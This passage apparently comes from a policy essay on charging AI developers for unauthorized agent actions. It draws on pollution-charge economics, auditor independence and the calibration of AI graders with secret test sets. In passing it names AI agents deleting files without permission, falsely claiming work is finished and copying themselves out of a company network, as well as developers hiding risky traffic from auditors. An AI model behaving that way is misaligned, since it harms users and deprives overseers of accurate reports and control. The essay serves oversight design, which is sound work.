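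*Buying Data from Consumers*, a study of an American car insurer, reports that safer drivers were more likely to accept tracking in exchange for a possible discount, and that drivers became 30% safer while they were tracked. But many drivers were reluctant to join, the insurer had to offer large discounts, and the rest did not follow when the safer drivers joined. AI developers are few and have accountants and lawyers, so they would probably respond more readily to a saving of $2 million than drivers do to a discount, though they may also have more to hide.

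Oil Change International (2025), a campaign group that wants to phase out gas, says there is no empirical evidence that voluntary certification of natural gas in the United States reduces methane emissions, and that the certification lacks transparency. This suggests that a certificate by itself isn't worth much. It doesn't refute the idea of a moving default, because these certificates aren't tied to a tax on uncertified gas.

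For AI, the biggest obstacle is measuring the total number of unauthorized actions by agents. An aircraft can measure methane over a whole region without knowing which company leaked it, but unauthorized actions don't accumulate in a place where they can be measured together. The regulator could recruit a panel of people who agree to share all their AI conversations, regardless of developer, and estimate the total from those. A panel with a million conversations for each developer would contain about 90 unauthorized actions, only 10 of them from A. It would therefore give a much better estimate of the total, which this method needs, than of A's rate. But people who use AI agents for something illegal wouldn't join the panel, and businesses might not be allowed to.

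Certification can also push harm elsewhere. Hemous and colleagues simulated a scheme for Brazilian steel sold to rich countries. The scheme achieved almost three-quarters of the gains of a global carbon tax under the best restrictions on who could certify, but without restrictions it did slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because dirtier firms expanded to supply the markets that clean firms left. An AI developer could likewise certify the products it sells in the country that imposes the charge and run its less careful agents everywhere else.

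Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version of opt-in certification with a legal reward. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Because the reward is legal protection rather than a lower bill, a developer that barely qualifies would seem to get as much as the best one. Staying out also would not become more expensive as others join.

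Ball's argument for regulating companies instead of individual models is useful for any charge, though. He argues that developers update their models almost weekly and that "the model" may stop being a single fixed thing. If a charge covered all of a company's conversations, the regulator wouldn't have to decide when an update becomes a new model.

### Charging the group for its total

If certification also fails, the regulator could charge every developer for what the whole group does. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, designed this kind of charge for farms that drain into the same stream. An official can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell which farm it came from, and the amount also depends on the weather.

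Let x be the measured total, X the target and t the rate. Each farm pays

**t(x − X)**

and receives money when the result is negative. The regulator can add a fixed penalty, k, for every farm when the total exceeds the target, or use the penalty alone.

In the AI example, suppose the total is 90,000 events and the target is 60,000. At $100 per event, each of the three developers pays $3 million for the 30,000 excess events, so the regulator collects $9 million. If A prevents 1,000 of its own events, it saves $100,000, just as it would under a tax on its own events. B and C also save $100,000 each without doing anything, but that doesn't reduce A's incentive.

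This works only because the government keeps the money. Segerson, following Holmstrom, explains that free-riding disappears once total payments no longer have to equal total damages. A refund would bring free-riding back. With three equal developers, each would pay $3 million and get $3 million back. If A prevented 1,000 events, its payment and refund would both fall by $100,000, so its net payment would still be zero.

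The result is even worse when the developers have unequal output. Suppose one of the three produces half of the total. It pays in $3 million and gets back $4.5 million. Each additional event from its own model adds $100 to its charge and $150 to its refund, so it gains $50. A regulator could use a group charge or a refund, but it shouldn't combine them in this way.

An unrefunded group charge would still need somewhere to measure the total. Phishing emails are a possible case, because email companies see the messages arrive and might be able to estimate how many came from language models without knowing which developers made the models. But criminals can use models that run on their own computers, and the developers in the group would have to pay for those messages as well. Segerson acknowledges that her scheme requires a lot of information, including the damage from the pollution and the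 effect of each farm's precautions on the total. She had watershed models in mind for estimating that effect, and AI regulators have nothing comparable.

### Adding unlike harms

A charge on one kind of event leaves out everything else that agents and chatbots do wrong. To cover several kinds of event, the regulator needs a common unit.

Germany's Wastewater Charges Act converts different water pollutants into damage units and charges €35.79 per unit. One unit is 50 kilograms of oxygen-consuming substances (measured by the oxygen needed to break them down), 25 kilograms of nitrogen, 3 kilograms of phosphorus or 20 grams of mercury. A plant that discharges 5,000 kilograms of oxygen-consuming substances, 500 kilograms of nitrogen and 200 grams of mercury has 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 units and pays about €4,650.

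On this scale, a gram of mercury counts as much as 2.5 kilograms of oxygen-consuming substances. That ratio reflects a judgement about effects on fish, drinking water and much else. It can't be calculated from molecular masses, as the factor for converting nitrogen monoxide into nitrogen dioxide can. The German legislature wrote the ratio into the act, and plants can plan around it because it stays the same from one charge bill to the next.

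An AI measure could count either one unauthorized deletion or 20 false claims of finished work as one unit. The choice of weights would matter a great deal, as it does for benchmark scores and risk-weighted permits. It may matter less when people who disagree about the exact weights agree on their rough size.

Suppose two developers have equal output. The first has 1,000 serious events and 40,000 minor ones, and the second has 2,000 serious events and 10,000 minor ones. Their totals are equal if a serious event counts as 30 minor ones. If every expert thinks the weight should be between 50 and 500, they all agree that the second developer should pay the first, but they disagree about how much. If the regulator fixes the total charge at $20 million, the second developer pays a net $1 million at a weight of 50 and about $3 million at a weight of 500.

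A regulator could use this as a test before including a new kind of event. If the choice among plausible weights doesn't change who pays whom, it could include the event with a weight near the low end. Otherwise, it could leave the event out and deal with it through a direct requirement.

Someone would still have to choose the weights. A legislature has the authority, but it would struggle to keep up with new kinds of fault. An agency could revise the weights more often, but developers would then lobby it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) argues that whoever defines the benchmarks has more lasting influence than whoever writes the law. She wants published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. She adds that an agency revising binding rules should consult openly and give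 reasons for each change.

For harms that already lead to lawsuits or insurance claims, the agency could base the weights on average payouts. That would give it a defensible figure for a deleted database, but it would be much less useful for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's delusions, and useless for help with biological weapons, which has led to no claims so far.

### A test gas for graders

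An AI grader would need a set of conversations in which the regulator already knows what went wrong, equivalent to the gases that Swedish plants use for their monthly tests.

An independent body could collect real agent runs from all the developers, remove the personal details and have several experts label each run independently. It would use runs without faults to measure how often the grader raises false alarms, and runs with faults, from obvious to borderline, to measure how many the grader misses. The body would mix these labelled runs into ordinary traffic before grading, so that neither the developer nor the grader could tell them apart. It would have to keep the set secret and replace it regularly as agents and their tools changed.

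The set could be fairly small. If a grader detects about 90% of faults, 385 known faults are enough to estimate its detection rate to within three percentage points. Finding them would be hard, because at 30 events per million runs, experts would have to read about 13 million randomly chosen runs to collect 385.

In practice, the body would have to use a screening tool to find likely faults, or invent some. Either method would favour faults that are easy to recognize, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. The body might also be tempted to drop the runs on which its experts disagreed. That would exaggerate the grader's accuracy further, because graders miss borderline faults most often.

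Conversations labelled by experts could never be as accurate a reference as a bottle of calibration gas. A supplier can weigh the nitrogen oxides that go into the bottle, but the labels depend on people agreeing. If the experts disagree about a tenth of the faults, nobody can calibrate a grader to within 1%. This lower accuracy would be acceptable for a charge with margins of 10% to 20%, provided the same conversations were used for every developer.

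A failed test should have consequences, as it does in Sweden. Suppose A's grader fails a monthly test and A loses a month of readings. If the regulator applied the full default for that month, A would pay for about 8,300 events instead of about 830, which would add $750,000 to a yearly charge of $1 million. Sweden's rule for short gaps, which charges one and a half times the normal amount, would add about $42,000. This milder rule seems better for a first failure, because a regulator wants developers to test often and report the results honestly.

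### When the firm no longer chooses its auditor

Even a perfect test set is of little use if the person running the test wants the developer to pass. The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many plants had to hire an environmental auditor every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report an experiment with 473 of these plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

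- the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- a separate team repeated some of the measurements, without warning the auditor
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

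The last result matters most for a charge because it suggests that firms respond to honest measurement when a regulator backs it. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so it is less clear which of them made the measurements honest. A regulator that copied the random assignment but left out the fixed fee or the repeat measurements couldn't count on the same effect.

This problem may not be limited to Indian regulators. Pande and Ryan (2023) argue in a lecture that corruption and weak monitoring limit environmental policy everywhere, and that poorer states differ only in degree. An AI auditor with only about five possible clients would seem to have at least as strong a reason to please them as an auditor with hundreds of potential factory clients.

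AI is clearly harder to measure in one respect, because an auditor depends on the developer for records, whereas the team in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney and take another sample. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) describes how a firm can invest in making itself harder to inspect, for example by setting up clean but useless areas of a plant to show the inspector. A developer could do something similar by routing its riskiest customers through a separate service and giving auditors the records of the main one. The auditor would have to compare those records with the company's bills and computing logs.

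### Who could act as the laboratory in 2026

No organization does for AI what an accredited laboratory does for Swedish boilers. Khan writes that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". She also points out that under OpenAI's framework, the developer would hire and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The standard remedies are to rotate auditors and to have someone other than the developer select them.

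State governments have begun to build parts of such a system. A public registry of AI auditors, California's approach, would let a regulator find auditors and assign them at random. But a registry wouldn't create more auditors or show that those listed can measure a rate of 10 events per million. Accreditation would have to include a practical test, perhaps with the same secret set of conversations used to calibrate the graders.

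Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, a useful deadline for training people. Whether those audits would help with a charge depends on what the auditors check. The annual audits in OpenAI's framework, which builds on the Illinois measure and others, would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company samples its traffic every week, as promised, without finding out whether the measured rate is right. For billing, the auditor would have to take its own sample, run its own grader and compare the results.

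Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, would be better placed to do it. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having them and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. An evaluator with access all year could draw samples without warning and notice if the company moved traffic elsewhere. But access alone did not make the Gujarat auditors honest. If a company can choose and dismiss its evaluators, they have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors had under the old arrangement. Evaluators who share an office with the staff may also come to share their views.

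The government could do the measuring itself. Khan thinks this option deserves serious consideration because the United States has only about five frontier developers, and the usual reason for using private assessors is that officials have too many firms to handle. The natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for it. She thinks skilled staff will be scarcer than computing power. Most people with the right experience have worked for the companies they would have to measure, so she calls for rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

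A mixed arrangement seems the most practical. A public body would own the definitions and the test set, assign private auditors at random, and pay them from a central fund. Its own staff would repeat a fraction of the auditors' work. In the illustrative scheme, repeating a fifth of the 2,700 reviews would mean checking 540 flags, which would take about 180 hours. The main expense would be access to the traffic and a second grader. If the whole arrangement cost $5 million a year, it would take more than half of the $9 million pot. Sterner put administration at 0.5% of the Swedish charge in 2011, and the agency kept about 2% in 2024. For $5 million to be 2% of the AI charge, the price would have to be about $2,800 per event, and for it to be 0.5%, about $11,100.

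### What the charge would still leave out

Models with openly released weights would mostly escape the charge, because even with a default value, it can't be calculated without a count of conversations. Khan finds a similar gap in OpenAI's proposed incident reporting. Ball thinks that the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweigh their additional risks for now, but that this could change.

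The charge would also have little effect on a company's own use of its agents. A developer would pay $100 if its agent copied itself out of the company's network. Raising the price for that one event wouldn't help much, because such events are too rare to meter.

The charge would also not cover help with biological weapons, or slow harms such as emotional dependence, which can't be seen in any single conversation. A regulator would have to address these with direct requirements. Otherwise, a developer with limited safety staff might move people from these problems to the one subject to the charge.

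Even the charged event could become a poor measure of the harm. The definition counts an action only if the user didn't permit it, so the easiest way to lower the rate may be to make the agent ask for permission at every step. Some users would read each request and stop a mistake in time, but many would soon click "yes" without looking, and the agent would go on deleting the wrong files with their permission. The measured rate would fall a lot. To find out whether the harm had fallen too, the regulator would have to measure something the charge doesn't cover, such as how often people restore files from a backup after an agent finishes.
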